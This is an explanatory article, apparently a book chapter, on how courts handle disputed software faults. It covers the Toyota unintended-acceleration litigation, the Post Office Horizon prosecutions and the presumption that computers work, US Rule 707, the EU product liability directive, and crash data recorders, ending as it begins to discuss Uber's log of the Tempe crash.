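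NHTSA searched its records for signs of Task X deaths. Most deaths should have only mild effects. The accelerator would stop responding, the engine would lose power when the driver touched the brake, and the monitor chip would store a fault code. For every crash like Bookout's, many drivers should therefore have reported a dead accelerator or a stalled engine. NHTSA found no sign of this pattern in its complaints or in warranty data for any Toyota with electronic throttle control. Some drivers may have restarted the car and forgotten about it, but the absence of this pattern is still the best public evidence that Task X rarely died.

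### The dispute over the Brake Echo Check

The most detailed criticism of Barr's theory concerns the Brake Echo Check, a safeguard on the monitor chip that compares two brake signals. The chip reads one directly from the brake switch and receives the other from the main processor. If Task X stops running, the main processor's signal freezes, so the two disagree as soon as the driver presses or fully releases the brake. About 200 milliseconds later the check returns the throttle to idle, and about three seconds after that it stalls the engine.

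David Cummings, a software engineer, set out the case against Barr's theory in a peer-reviewed article in 2016. *Why every embedded software developer should care about the Toyota verdict* (Cummings, 2017) gives that article's conclusion that the theory was technically flawed and the jury reached the wrong verdict. Cummings worked from the trial testimony and slides and had not seen Toyota's code. Several carmakers hired his company after that review.

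Cummings asked where the driver's foot was when Task X died. NHTSA worked through the same three cases and came to similar answers.

| Driver's foot | Throttle when Task X dies | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| On the accelerator | Stuck at its last opening | Pressing the brake triggers the check, which closes the throttle |
| On the brake | Stuck at idle | The car brakes normally |
| On neither pedal | Stuck at idle | The car brakes normally, and pressing the brake triggers the check |

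The throttle is at idle in the second case because the driver has already let go of the accelerator. Task X runs every eight milliseconds, so if a driver takes a fifth of a second to move from one pedal to the other, the task runs 25 times in between and has ample time to close the throttle.

The plaintiffs answered that a driver who is already braking must fully release the pedal to trigger the check. Barr cited evidence from Cooper that many drivers who pump the brakes never release it fully. This explanation also fits the loss of vacuum, since Bookout could have used up the booster's reserve without triggering the check.

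The answer is correct about the check, but it does not explain why the throttle was open. Bookout said in a deposition that she had braked to leave the highway. Barr accepted at trial that she had slowed successfully, and he understood the acceleration to have begun somewhere on the ramp. If she was still braking when Task X died, the throttle should have been stuck at idle. If she had gone back to the accelerator by then, her next press of the brake should have triggered the check.

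Under this theory, something had to open the throttle while her foot was on the brake. Barr suggested that the error that stopped Task X had also overwritten the throttle command, and compared memory errors to ricocheting bullets. Both effects are necessary, because Task X would correct a false command within eight milliseconds if it were still running, and the throttle would stay at idle if Task X stopped but the command was intact.

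Cummings objected that Barr had no evidence of this second effect. Barr had not named a bug that would overwrite the throttle command, or shown that the command was stored near the bit that kept Task X running. NHTSA added that nobody had demonstrated both effects together in a test.

How much this matters depends on whether a single error can both kill Task X and overwrite the throttle command. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each happens on one trip in a million. If the two are independent, they will coincide on one trip in a trillion. But if one in a hundred of the errors that kill Task X also overwrites the command, both will happen on one trip in 100 million, which is 10,000 times as often.

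Barr also testified that the Brake Echo Check was not fully reliable, but said he would need to look at his report to recall why. The check had worked as designed in every test he discussed. The public evidence favors Cummings's argument, though Barr's sealed report may contain his reasons.

Other engineers disagreed with the critique. Koopman published a rebuttal, and *Koopman replies to concerns over Toyota UA case* (Squair, 2017) quotes Peter Ladkin, another participant in a mailing list on system safety, who called Cummings's arguments poor. According to another message in the same source, Toyota had every opportunity to challenge the plaintiffs' evidence in detail at the trial and did not do so.

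Toyota answered the theory in general terms. According to Koopman, its expert testified that no realistic fault explained the crash and that the fail-safes would catch any realistic failure. But Barr listed ten chapters of his report that the expert had not rebutted, including those on the operating system and the watchdog. That helps explain the verdict, though a party's failure to rebut a claim is weak evidence that the claim is true.

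Barr and Koopman had interests too, since the plaintiffs paid both as experts. Koopman, like Cummings, had not seen the source code, but he told the jury that Toyota's 10,000 or so global variables made the car unsafe and that the right number, academically, was zero. Cummings then examined Ballista, a program from a project that Koopman had led, and counted at least 68 global variables in 8,552 lines. At that rate, a million lines would contain nearly 8,000. The comparison undermines the count as a general measure of bad programming, but software that controls a car's throttle should meet a stricter standard than Ballista.

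Cummings also describes readers who thought that software this bad must have caused the crash, even if Barr's theory failed. Bad code makes software failures more likely in general, but to blame it for one crash, an investigator also has to compare it with the other possible causes.

### Weighing a software fault against a wrong pedal

Bayes' rule is a way to make that comparison. It combines how common each cause is with how well each explains the evidence:

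posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Here the prior odds are the frequency of runaways caused by software divided by the frequency of runaways caused by pedal error. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if software was the cause, divided by its probability if the driver pressed the wrong pedal. The posterior odds are the probability that software caused the runaway divided by the probability that pedal error did, given the evidence.

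All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose pedal error causes a runaway on one trip in 10 million. Suppose the evidence from the crash, including Schwarz's account, had a 60% chance of arising if software was to blame and 3% if Bookout pressed the wrong pedal. The likelihood ratio is then 60 ÷ 3, or 20, which is strongly in the plaintiffs' favour. As before, Task X dies on one trip in a million, and we don't know how often the same error also opens the throttle. For simplicity, every such double failure causes a runaway, and pedal error is the only other possible cause.

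| Task X deaths that also open the throttle | Software runaways | Prior odds | Posterior odds | Probability that software was the cause |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 million trips | 1 to 1 | 20 to 1 | 95% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 million trips | 1 to 10 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion trips | 1 to 100 | 1 to 5 | 17% |
| 1 in 1 million (coincidence) | 1 in 1 trillion trips | 1 to 100,000 | 1 to 5,000 | 0.02% |

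The evidence from the crash is the same in every row, but the probability that software caused it ranges from near certainty to almost zero. With these numbers, the plaintiffs should win only if software runaways are more than one-twentieth as common as runaways caused by pedal error. If the evidence were weaker, with a likelihood ratio of 5 instead of 20, the probability in the second row would fall from 67% to 33%.

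Investigators know much more about pedal error than about task death. NHTSA has studied pedal error for decades. It reviewed complaints that the owner had collected about 158 Corollas and attributed 105 of the incidents to a wrong pedal or late braking. Data from the cars supported that finding in 17 of them. Complaint counts do not give a rate per trip, and some of the classifications rest on NHTSA's assumption that a car with sound brakes would have stopped, but they show that drivers make this mistake. If pedal error happened on one trip in a million instead of one in 10 million, the probability in the second row would be 17%.

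Nobody has a comparable count of how often software tasks have died in cars on the road. NHTSA saw "no factual basis for assigning any level of probability" to Barr's theories. Barr could reply that Toyota's software had erased the evidence needed to calculate a probability.

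## Who must prove what when the software evidence is incomplete

Courts have to decide cases even when nobody can estimate how likely a software fault was. The burden of proof determines who loses if the evidence doesn't settle the question, and legal systems assign it differently. In an American product case, the injured person has the burden but can sometimes prove a defect indirectly. English criminal courts presume that a computer was working properly, so a defendant who blames the computer has to find some evidence that it wasn't. The European Union's new product liability rules let a court presume that a product was defective, and the maker then has to disprove this.

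### The bug found after the deadline

Ida St. John's case tested the American approach. In April 2009 St. John, who was 83, stopped at a sign outside a school in Columbus, Georgia. She later testified that when she took her foot off the brake to turn right, her 2005 Camry accelerated by itself and the brakes did not slow it. The car crossed the school grounds, hit a tree and struck a brick column at the gymnasium entrance. Her estate continued the case after she died in 2012, but did not claim that the crash directly caused her death.

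The case was harder to explain than Bookout's because the car accelerated from a stop. If Task X had stopped running, the throttle would only have frozen at idle, so the estate had to identify something that could have opened it.

In May 2013 the estate's experts found a candidate, which they called the full throttle bug. The software checked whether each calculated throttle angle was within set limits. Barr testified that an error in this check could make the software ignore the calculated angle and use a stored value of 84 degrees, which is wide open. An idling throttle is open about 6.5 degrees. Carl Muckenhirn, another of its experts, said the error required low voltage and a particular setting of a "limp home" flag. When Toyota's lawyers questioned him, he could not remember which setting, and he did not have the source code with him.

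In *St. John v. Toyota Motor Sales, U.S.A., Inc.* (2013), the US District Court for the Central District of California required first expert reports by 12 April and rebuttals by 6 June, and it closed expert discovery on 8 July. Barr's detailed report on the bug came on 1 August, and Judge James Selna struck it out on 20 August. A party may use a late report if the delay was justified or harmless. Selna accepted that reviewing millions of lines of code was an unenviable task, but Barr had known about the bug for more than two months. Toyota would also have needed its own expert to respond, and the schedule left no time for that. The ruling did not settle whether the bug was real or could have caused the crash.

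### What the jury could hear from each expert

Federal judges screen expert testimony before a jury hears it, under a test named after *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, a 1993 Supreme Court case. The judge checks that the expert is qualified, has enough facts and has applied a reliable method to them. It helps if someone has tested the theory, if other experts have reviewed it, if its error rate is known and if the field accepts it. The judge is not supposed to decide whether the expert is right. The other side can attack weak but admissible testimony in cross-examination.

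Selna applied this test to seven software and electronics experts in *In re Toyota Motor Corp. Unintended Acceleration* (2013), which he decided in the same month as the Bookout verdict. All but Arora were the estate's witnesses.

| Expert | What the jury could hear | What Selna excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Muckenhirn | Memory corruption can open an idling throttle; the shared voltage converter is a single point of failure | The full throttle bug |
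| Barr | How tasks can die, with unpredictable results; how the fail-safes could have missed it | The full throttle bug; the death of Task X in particular; a theory of "partial" task death missing from his report; the cause of the crash |
| Jones | How tasks can die; Toyota's coding standards | How the fail-safes worked, which he did not know; the cause of the crash |
| Van Schoor | Safer alternative designs; similar incidents; coding standards | Whether St. John was in control of the car; a brake-switch fault that mattered only in cruise control |
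| Loudon | Toyota's software development; a safer brake override | What Toyota knew; the cause of the crash |
| Koopman | The shared converter made the system unsafe | Nothing |
| Arora, for Toyota | All of his opinions | Nothing |

Selna excluded Barr's testimony on Task X because it did not fit a crash that began from a standstill. None of the estate's software experts could tell the jury that software had caused the crash. Selna wrote that they had reliably identified possible causes, but that the step from there to the actual cause was "too tenuous".

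The experts also could not testify that St. John had pressed the brake, although their theories depended on it. They could say that they were assuming she had. Selna left it to the jury to decide which pedal she had pressed.

The theory about the full throttle bug failed a second time here. Muckenhirn had said the bug could be tested, but nobody had tested it, so Selna barred every expert from mentioning it. But he admitted the vaguer testimony about memory corruption and single points of failure, because he thought nobody could be expected to "test the untestable". The result is awkward, because an expert has to test a precise fault but may not have to test a general weakness. The distinction makes some sense, since an untested claim that could have been checked is a poor basis for a verdict, and the general testimony was admissible only to show what was possible. Still, it gives lawyers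 a reason to be cautious about a specific theory they have no time to test.

### Inferring a defect without naming it

Toyota asked Selna to dismiss the case without a trial because the estate could not identify a defect that had opened the throttle. He refused, holding that Georgia law requires a plaintiff to prove that a defect existed and caused the injury, but not to specify the defect.

The estate could rely on circumstantial evidence, meaning facts from which a jury can infer what nobody directly observed. Georgia's courts had already allowed this for manufacturing defects. In one case, a blowout had destroyed the allegedly defective part of a tyre. The court let the claim go ahead because otherwise a manufacturer would escape liability whenever a defect destroyed the evidence of itself. No published Georgia decision had extended this reasoning to design defects. Selna predicted that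 the state's supreme court would do so here, because Toyota's software kept no record of its own failures and the estate could not "trace the untraceable". He added that a record showing no failures would have helped Toyota, but without any record, the lack of evidence was inconclusive.

St. John's own testimony supplied most of the missing evidence. The only serious competing explanation was that she had pressed the wrong pedal. If the jury believed her, it would reject that explanation and accept that the car had malfunctioned. The experts' evidence then made a design defect a plausible reason for the malfunction.

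Toyota replied that the fail-safes would have closed the throttle when St. John braked. Barr answered, as he had in the Bookout case, that the driver first had to release the brake fully, and he estimated that the release had to last about a fifth of a second. St. John had said that she took her foot off the brake, but nobody had asked her about timing that precise while it was still possible to do so. Selna let the jury infer that she might not have released the brake for long enough.

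Two claims survived, one for defective design and one for failure to warn drivers. The design-defect claim required weighing the design's risks against its usefulness and the alternatives, so Toyota's coding practices were relevant even though no expert could link them to the crash. The estate also proposed two safer designs: an override that compared the brake pedal with the throttle itself, and a pump to keep the brakes' vacuum from running out. On the failure to warn, a search of Toyota's customer complaints for unintentional acceleration had returned about 60,000 results, though the executive who reported this thought most concerned a different problem. Selna dismissed the manufacturing-defect claim, which the estate was no longer pursuing. He also dismissed the negligence claim, because Georgia does not allow a separate claim for negligent design.

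The settlement talks that halted the case meant that no jury ever applied these rulings.

### *Jarvis v. Ford* and the question of frequency

Selna cited *Jarvis v. Ford*, an earlier case about a runaway car, to support admitting expert testimony that did not identify a specific defect. He relied on Georgia cases and the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, for the burden of proof. But *Jarvis*, decided under New York law, contains the fuller argument.

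Kathleen Jarvis started her six-day-old Ford Aerostar in her driveway in 1991. She testified that the van took off and would not stop, although she pumped the brake with both feet and looked down to check that they were on the right pedal. The van travelled about 330 feet and overturned in a ditch, and she suffered a serious head injury. Her expert, Samuel Sero, suggested that two simultaneous electrical faults in the cruise control had opened the throttle. He had reproduced the effect on a model of the system but had no physical evidence that it had happened in her van, and some of the faults he described would have left no trace. Five other Aerostar owners described similar experiences to the jury, and Ford had received reports about 560 vans.

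The jury put 65% of the blame on Ford and 35% on Jarvis. The trial judge set the verdict aside, partly because Jarvis had offered no evidence of how often the faults Sero described would occur. An appeal court reinstated it, and Judge Sotomayor (2002) held in *Jarvis v. Ford Motor Company* that the trial judge had been wrong to require proof of a specific defect. If the jury believed Jarvis about the pedals, it could infer that the van was defective, and Sero only had to show that such a malfunction was possible. Ford could have been negligent even if the fault was very rare, because a runaway van might kill someone and, according to Sero, a cheap switch would have prevented it.

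The two judges disagreed about the unknown rate of failure, which also makes the Bookout crash hard to assess. Under *Jarvis*, a jury can decide without knowing that rate if it finds the driver convincing. This protects people who could never obtain the rate, but it relies heavily on the driver's memory of which pedal was down, and a sincere driver may still misremember.

The approach also depends on having a witness. Sotomayor wrote that Jarvis would have needed stronger scientific evidence if rescuers had found her unconscious, with no memory of the accident and no other witnesses. Someone harmed by an AI agent working unattended may be in the same position, with nobody able to describe what happened just before the harm.

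### When the product is still there to inspect

A recent ruling is less favorable to plaintiffs. In September 2016, Millentine Coates crashed a 2002 Ford Explorer in the US Virgin Islands. She said the airbags had gone off by themselves and made her lose control. The airbag control module should have recorded the event but recorded nothing, and nobody could explain why. Coates argued that the missing record amounted to destruction of the best evidence.

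The federal appeal court rejected that argument in August 2026. Judge Porter (2026), in *Coates v. Ford Motor Company*, held that a plaintiff cannot ask a jury to infer an unspecified defect when the product is still available to inspect. Coates's expert had recommended taking the module apart and finding a missing sensor, but no one had done either. The court added that her evidence would have been too weak anyway, because the car was 14 years old and had had three owners and several accidents and repairs.

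The decision predicts the law of the Virgin Islands, so it does not overrule *Jarvis* or Selna's ruling, and Porter acknowledges that courts elsewhere are divided. Its reasoning could still hurt people who blame software. A court could treat St. John's engine computer as available for inspection even if no inspection could reveal what had happened in it, and could treat a surviving copy of an AI model's weights the same way. The point about the car's age applies less to software, which does not wear out and stays as the maker sold it unless someone changes it.

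### England's presumption and the Post Office

In the Toyota cases the software was the product on trial. In the Post Office prosecutions it was, in effect, the main witness.

Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 barred English courts from admitting a computer-produced document unless someone showed that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing the section. The Law Gazette reports that the Post Office had wanted the repeal because prosecutions could fail on the rule's technical requirements. Parliament passed the repeal in 1999, and it took effect in 2000.

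Since then the courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that a defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the software may not have been working correctly. The side relying on the evidence then has to prove that the software was working correctly.

The Post Office cases show how heavy this seemingly light burden could be. From around 2000, branches used an accounting system called Horizon, supplied by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed that a branch should have more cash than it had, the Post Office often held the subpostmaster who ran the branch responsible. It prosecuted many subpostmasters for theft or false accounting. The prosecution still had to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, but Horizon's figure was often the main evidence that any money was missing.

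Subpostmasters could see what their terminals displayed, but Fujitsu held the records of faults. They needed those records to challenge Horizon, but they had to give a court some reason to think Horizon was faulty before it would order disclosure. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, argued at her trial in 2010 that Horizon had caused her shortfall. The judge refused her lawyers' requests for wider disclosure, and the jury convicted her of theft. Judges often refuse such requests in disputes over computer evidence beyond the Post Office cases, according to *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020), published by IALS, a legal research institute in London.

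The fault records came out in a civil case that more than 500 subpostmasters brought against the Post Office. In his Horizon Issues judgment of December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser drew on Fujitsu engineers' notes on individual faults and on the company's log of known errors, which the Post Office had resisted disclosing. These records showed that bugs had caused false shortfalls in branch accounts many times. In 2015, for example, a subpostmaster moved £8,000 in cash between two branches, but Horizon recorded the transfer four times, creating a false shortfall of £24,000. Fraser concluded that the original version of Horizon was not remotely robust. He also found that Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts without the subpostmaster knowing.

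The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's, because the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon properly and disclose its faults. Parliament then took the unusual step of quashing convictions by legislation, in an Act that the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) dates to 24 May 2024. The firm reports that more than 900 subpostmasters were convicted on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015.

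### Why the presumption has survived

The government has been reluctant to blame the presumption. According to DIGIT, a technology news site, the government believes that the injustice came from deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and that a different presumption would not stop a party from misleading a court. That is partly right, since the Post Office withheld records that could have rebutted the presumption. But the presumption made withholding them much more effective. Without it, the Post Office would have had to offer some evidence that Horizon worked. Campaigners for reform argue in Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* that the evidence needed for a rebuttal is unlikely to be available without access to the system.

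Bringing back section 69 would not necessarily solve this. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords held that a witness familiar with a computer's ordinary operation could vouch for it without being a computer expert. A branch auditor might have testified in good faith that Horizon seemed to work. Disclosing the fault records would have been a better safeguard.

In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on reform. It proposed to cover material that software generates, including AI output, and to exclude breathalyser readings and material that a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs. An academic group, Probable Futures, suggested three levels of scrutiny, with the strictest for complex systems that work with probabilities, and wanted to move the burden of proof to the prosecution.

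Members of the House of Lords tried to abolish the presumption through a bill in March 2026. Their amendment would have admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. They withdrew it after discussions with the minister. According to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), Lord Arbuthnot, a longstanding campaigner for the subpostmasters, expected the government to change the rules of criminal procedure instead, which he said would leave the presumption in place. In the same debate, Baroness Kidron asked how anyone could challenge a faulty system without proper access to it, a problem that new rules would also have to address.

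The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Meeting on Friday 12th June, 2026* (2026) records the committee's view that its rules cannot determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter of common law, which judges develop through their decisions. The presumption is also common law, so the committee may be able to make it easier to challenge but not to remove it. Computer evidence was not on the meeting's agenda.

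The dispute now also covers Capture, a Post Office program that ran on individual computers before Horizon. The first appeal against a conviction based on Capture has gone to the Court of Appeal, and the Post Office is opposing it. Flinders (2026) reports in *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* that an influential group has told the Post Office there is a clear case that the Capture convictions are unsafe.

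### Proposed Rule 707 in the United States

In American courts, a lawyer can sometimes present a program's conclusions without calling an expert, and so avoid the screening that Barr and Koopman faced. Rule-makers have considered closing this gap with proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707. The rule would cover output that would be screened as expert testimony if it came from a person. The party offering the output would have to show that it rests on sufficient data and a reliable method. The output of simple scientific instruments would be exempt.

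The rule would have put the first burden in a Horizon-style case on the party relying on the software. It would do little for St. John, who was trying to prove that software had failed and was not relying on its output. Critics worry that it might encourage lawyers to offer machine output with no expert to cross-examine. The judiciary's rules committee published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. On the usual timetable, the rule could take effect in December 2027 at the earliest. The Utah Courts' *Rules of Evidence* (2026) include the state's own Rule 707 on machine-generated evidence, in force since 6 March 2026.

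### The European Union's presumptions

Directive 2024/2853, the EU's new product liability law, addresses the gap St. John's estate faced. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while older ones stay under the 1985 rules. It expressly treats software as a product, a point that plaintiffs in American cases over ChatGPT have had to argue. A maker is liable for harm caused by a defect even if the maker was not careless.

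Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence that it has. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court can also require the defendant to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand, which matters if the defendant would otherwise hand over unexplained data. Defendants can ask for disclosure from claimants too.

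Article 10 begins with the ordinary rule that the claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. It then allows several presumptions. The court presumes a defect if:

- the defendant fails to disclose evidence as ordered;
- the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm; or
- an "obvious malfunction" in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage.

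Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typical of that defect. The court also presumes a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but still faces "excessive difficulties" in proving it after disclosure, especially because of technical complexity. In the directive's preamble, machine learning is an example of such complexity, and claimants need not explain how an AI system's characteristics make their case harder to prove. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

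Suppose a woman with diabetes buys an insulin pump in 2027. A machine-learning model in the pump sets each dose from her blood sugar and the amount of carbohydrate she says she is about to eat. She normally needs one unit of insulin for every 10 grams. One evening she eats 30 grams, which calls for 3 units, but the pump delivers 30. Her blood sugar falls dangerously low and she spends a week in hospital.

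The patient's medical records and the dose shown on her insulin pump should make her claim plausible. She can then ask for the pump's logs, the version of the model it was running, test results and reports of similar overdoses. If the maker has these and refuses to hand them over, the court presumes that the pump was defective. Low blood sugar is a typical result of too much insulin, so the court would probably also presume that the defect caused hers.

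If the maker cooperates, its best defence may be that she typed 300 grams by mistake, much as a driver might press the wrong pedal. A log showing 300 grams would be strong evidence for this, though she could reply that a safe pump should have prompted her to confirm such a large meal. A log showing 30 grams would defeat the defence and point to an obvious malfunction.

The case is harder if the pump never recorded the entry. Article 9 covers only evidence that the defendant has, so the maker has not failed to disclose anything. The woman would have to persuade the court either that the overdose was an obvious malfunction or that a defect was likely and excessively hard to prove. If she succeeded, the lack of a log would hurt the maker, which would have no record to show that she had made a mistake. In Georgia, St. John's estate would have kept the burden of proof throughout the trial.

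### Objections to the directive

Trade associations for technology and medical-device companies argued that these presumptions come close to reversing the burden of proof. A maker may find it as hard as the claimant to explain a learned system's behaviour, and proving the absence of a defect can be harder than proving its presence. The associations also feared that claimants would use disclosure to search for a case or to obtain trade secrets. The requirements of plausibility and proportionality limit that risk, but national courts will decide how strictly to apply them.

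BEUC, which represents consumer groups across Europe, objected that the directive does too little and wanted a full reversal of the burden of proof. Under Article 10 an injured person may still have to pay for experts to show that a defect was likely. How much the broader presumption helps depends on the country, because the directive leaves the standard of proof to national law. German courts normally require the judge to be fully convinced, so a rule that accepts a likely defect could help claimants there considerably. It may add little in countries where claimants already need to show only that a defect is more likely than not. Courts would still need some way to judge what is likely, which was the difficulty with Toyota's software.

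The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss. Someone who loses a job offer because of a biased hiring model would have to use other laws. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims, with rules on disclosure and a presumption linking the fault to the AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Claimants in fault-based cases still depend on each country's ordinary rules of proof.

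The new product liability directive also depends on national law. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into their own law, and until a country does so, the directive does not normally bind one private party in a lawsuit against another. If a country misses the deadline, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but a claimant there could not rely on Article 10 directly against a private manufacturer.

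## Crash recorders and missing vehicle data

The 2005 Camrys in the Bookout and St. John cases had no event data recorder, a device that stores a few seconds of data around a crash, so there was no record of which pedals the driver had pressed. Nearly all new cars in the United States now have one. Its data can settle many disputes about what a driver did, but it can also mislead if the readings come from the same computer that is suspected of failing.

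### What a crash recorder stores

A crash recorder usually shares hardware with the computer that controls the air bags. While the car is running, the recorder writes readings to temporary memory, overwriting the oldest ones. In a crash, it copies the latest readings to permanent memory, using a small store of backup power in case the crash has cut off the battery.

In the US, Part 563 of Title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations sets standards for the recorders carmakers choose to fit, but doesn't require them to fit one. Under the version in NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2023), a recorder saves its data when the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h (5 mph) within 150 milliseconds, or when an air bag or similar device fires. It has to store 15 kinds of data. Most concern the crash itself, but three cover the driving just before it: the car's speed, the accelerator, and whether the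 brake was on.

For these three, the rule required five seconds of history at two readings a second, or 11 readings each. A tap on the brake that lasts less than half a second can fall between two readings. The timing is also imprecise, because a reading labelled "one second before the crash" may come from any moment between 1.1 seconds before the crash and the crash itself. If a driver moves from the accelerator to the brake in that interval, the record may appear to show both pedals down at once.

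The label "engine throttle" in Part 563 can also mislead, because it means how far the driver has pressed the accelerator, not how far the throttle has opened. The dispute in the Toyota cases was about whether the two matched, but the rule requires a record only of the accelerator position.

A five-second recording is often too short. At 60 miles an hour a car covers 440 feet in that time, so the recording may begin after the driver's first mistake. Researchers at Virginia Tech, working for NHTSA, found that five-second recorders missed the start of the driver's evasive steering in 64% of intersection crashes, 80% of rear-end crashes and 88% of crashes in which the car left the road. They calculated that 20 seconds of recording would cover drivers' actions before the crash in 90% of cases.

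In December 2024, NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) raised the requirement to 20 seconds at ten readings a second, which gives 201 readings for each measure instead of 11. The extra data for the seven affected measures is about 1.3 kilobytes per crash. Carmakers objected that some recorders would need new processors and more backup power, and their trade association estimated the average cost at $5.40 a vehicle.

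Carmakers were supposed to comply with the longer recording requirement from September 2027, but NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) postponed it. The requirement now applies to a quarter of each large manufacturer's new vehicles with recorders from September 2028 and to all of them from September 2031. Advocates for Highway & Auto Safety, a campaign group, objected that this is more than a decade after Congress's deadline for the rule.

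### What NHTSA read from Toyota's recorders

NHTSA received its first device for reading Toyota's recorders in March 2010. By early August it had inspected 58 vehicles from recent crashes blamed on unintended acceleration. NHTSA's *Technical Assessment of Toyota Electronic Throttle Control (ETC) Systems* (2011) gives the results.

| Finding | Vehicles |
|---|---:|
| No usable recorder data | 6 |
| Not unintended acceleration after all | 12 |
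| Floor mat trapped the accelerator | 1 |
| Driver probably pressed the wrong pedal, or both pedals | 39 |
| Total | 58 |

In five of the six vehicles without usable data, the impact had probably been too gentle to trigger the recorder. The recorder in the sixth held data from a different, milder collision. NHTSA believed that a repair shop had replaced the original recorder during $9,000 of work, removing the original crash data with it.

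In 29 of the 39 crashes that NHTSA attributed to drivers pressing the wrong pedal, the recorder showed no braking. In six more, the brake came on only in the last second or at impact, too late to slow the car much. One driver had apparently pressed both pedals, and NHTSA did not categorize the braking in the other three crashes. The accelerator reading was steady or rising in 35 of the 39.

In the crash with the trapped pedal, by contrast, the accelerator reading stayed constantly high while the brake was on throughout, which supported this driver's account. But the recorder could show only that the pedal was down. The inspectors needed physical evidence from the car to tell that a mat was holding it there.

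NHTSA chose these 58 vehicles from crashes in which it expected to find a readable recorder, so they were not a fair sample of the complaints and excluded cars like Bookout's. Of the 39 wrong-pedal crashes, 28 began at 15 miles an hour or less, mostly in driveways and car parks. NHTSA did not extend its conclusion to the rare, long, high-speed runaways, which it attributed to trapped pedals.

### Could the recorder repeat the computer's mistake?

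Some parties disputed the output of Toyota's prototype readers, so NHTSA checked them. It drove cars fitted with separate instruments on a test track and confirmed the recorders' readings for speed, accelerator and brake. It also compared several readers and versions of their software, and checked the data from each crash against the damage and the scene.

The track tests show that a recorder is accurate in a car that is working properly, but not what it stores when the electronics fail. A recorder gets its pedal readings from other parts of the car. If the accelerator reading passes through the engine computer, a fault there could both open the throttle and cause the recorder to store a false pedal position. The data would then look the same as if the driver had floored the accelerator.

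How much this weakens NHTSA's conclusion depends on the fault. If the software opened the throttle by itself, as Barr proposed, but the pedal reading stayed accurate, the recorder would show a released accelerator and a car gaining speed. In 35 of the 39 crashes it showed a pressed accelerator, which is strong evidence against that kind of failure in those cars. A fault that also corrupted the accelerator reading could escape detection, but unless it falsified the brake reading too, the driver did not brake. For the 29 crashes with no recorded braking, the driver pressing the wrong pedal is a much simpler explanation.

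Toyota's engine computer also stored error codes, but only when it detected a fault. A double sensor fault might imitate a pressed pedal. In the 2007–2010 Camry, this fault could escape detection only with precise electrical resistances and a specific order of events. Similar faults that didn't meet these conditions would be much more common and would leave codes, so NHTSA and NASA looked for those codes. NHTSA found none in Toyota's records of 188 incidents.

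The near-miss argument works for the sensors because the software that checks them would still be running. It is much weaker when a software task stops running. According to Barr, most of the error codes depended on Task X, so the failure could have disabled much of the system that was supposed to record it.

Disputes over pedal data continue with newer cars. A Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. Her family is suing both the driver and Tesla, according to *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot* (Stan, 2026). Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found the driver had fully pressed the accelerator, which overrode Tesla's driver-assistance system. The finding contradicts the driver's account that Autopilot was controlling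 the car. It does not decide the family's claim that the system's design was defective, because a jury could still ask whether the car should have obeyed the pedal.

### Toyota's inspection without the plaintiffs

Even an accurate recorder is less useful in court if one side examines it alone. In June 2012 Selna ruled on a case in which Toyota had inspected a crashed car's recorder without giving the plaintiffs a chance to attend. Nobody had shown that Toyota altered or deleted any data, so he refused to punish Toyota by ending the case and instead ordered a cautionary instruction to the jury.

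The plaintiffs also said that Toyota's representatives had moved a plastic piece in the engine during the inspection. Selna credited the plaintiffs' evidence on this point and ordered that jurors be told that the representatives' testimony about the piece deserved "greater caution" than that of other witnesses.

Reading a recorder normally leaves its data intact, so the plaintiffs could have read it again, but a second reading would have shown only what the recorder held after Toyota's inspection. If the two sides had copied the data together at the start, neither would have had to trust the other. Part 563 requires a recorder to lock its data against overwriting only if an air bag has fired, so prompt copying is especially important when none has.

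### Uber's log of the Tempe crash

Investigators of a 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, could read from a log what the software was doing in the seconds before impact, which Toyota's critics had to guess. On the night of 18 March, a Volvo SUV that Uber was testing as a self-driving car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. An operator in the driver's seat was supposed to take over in an emergency.

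Uber gave the NTSB comprehensive data on the SUV's 39 minutes on public roads. The data included what the sensors detected, how the system classified each object, what path it predicted for the object, and what it planned and did in response. At the investigators' request, Uber also provided a playback of the events before the crash.

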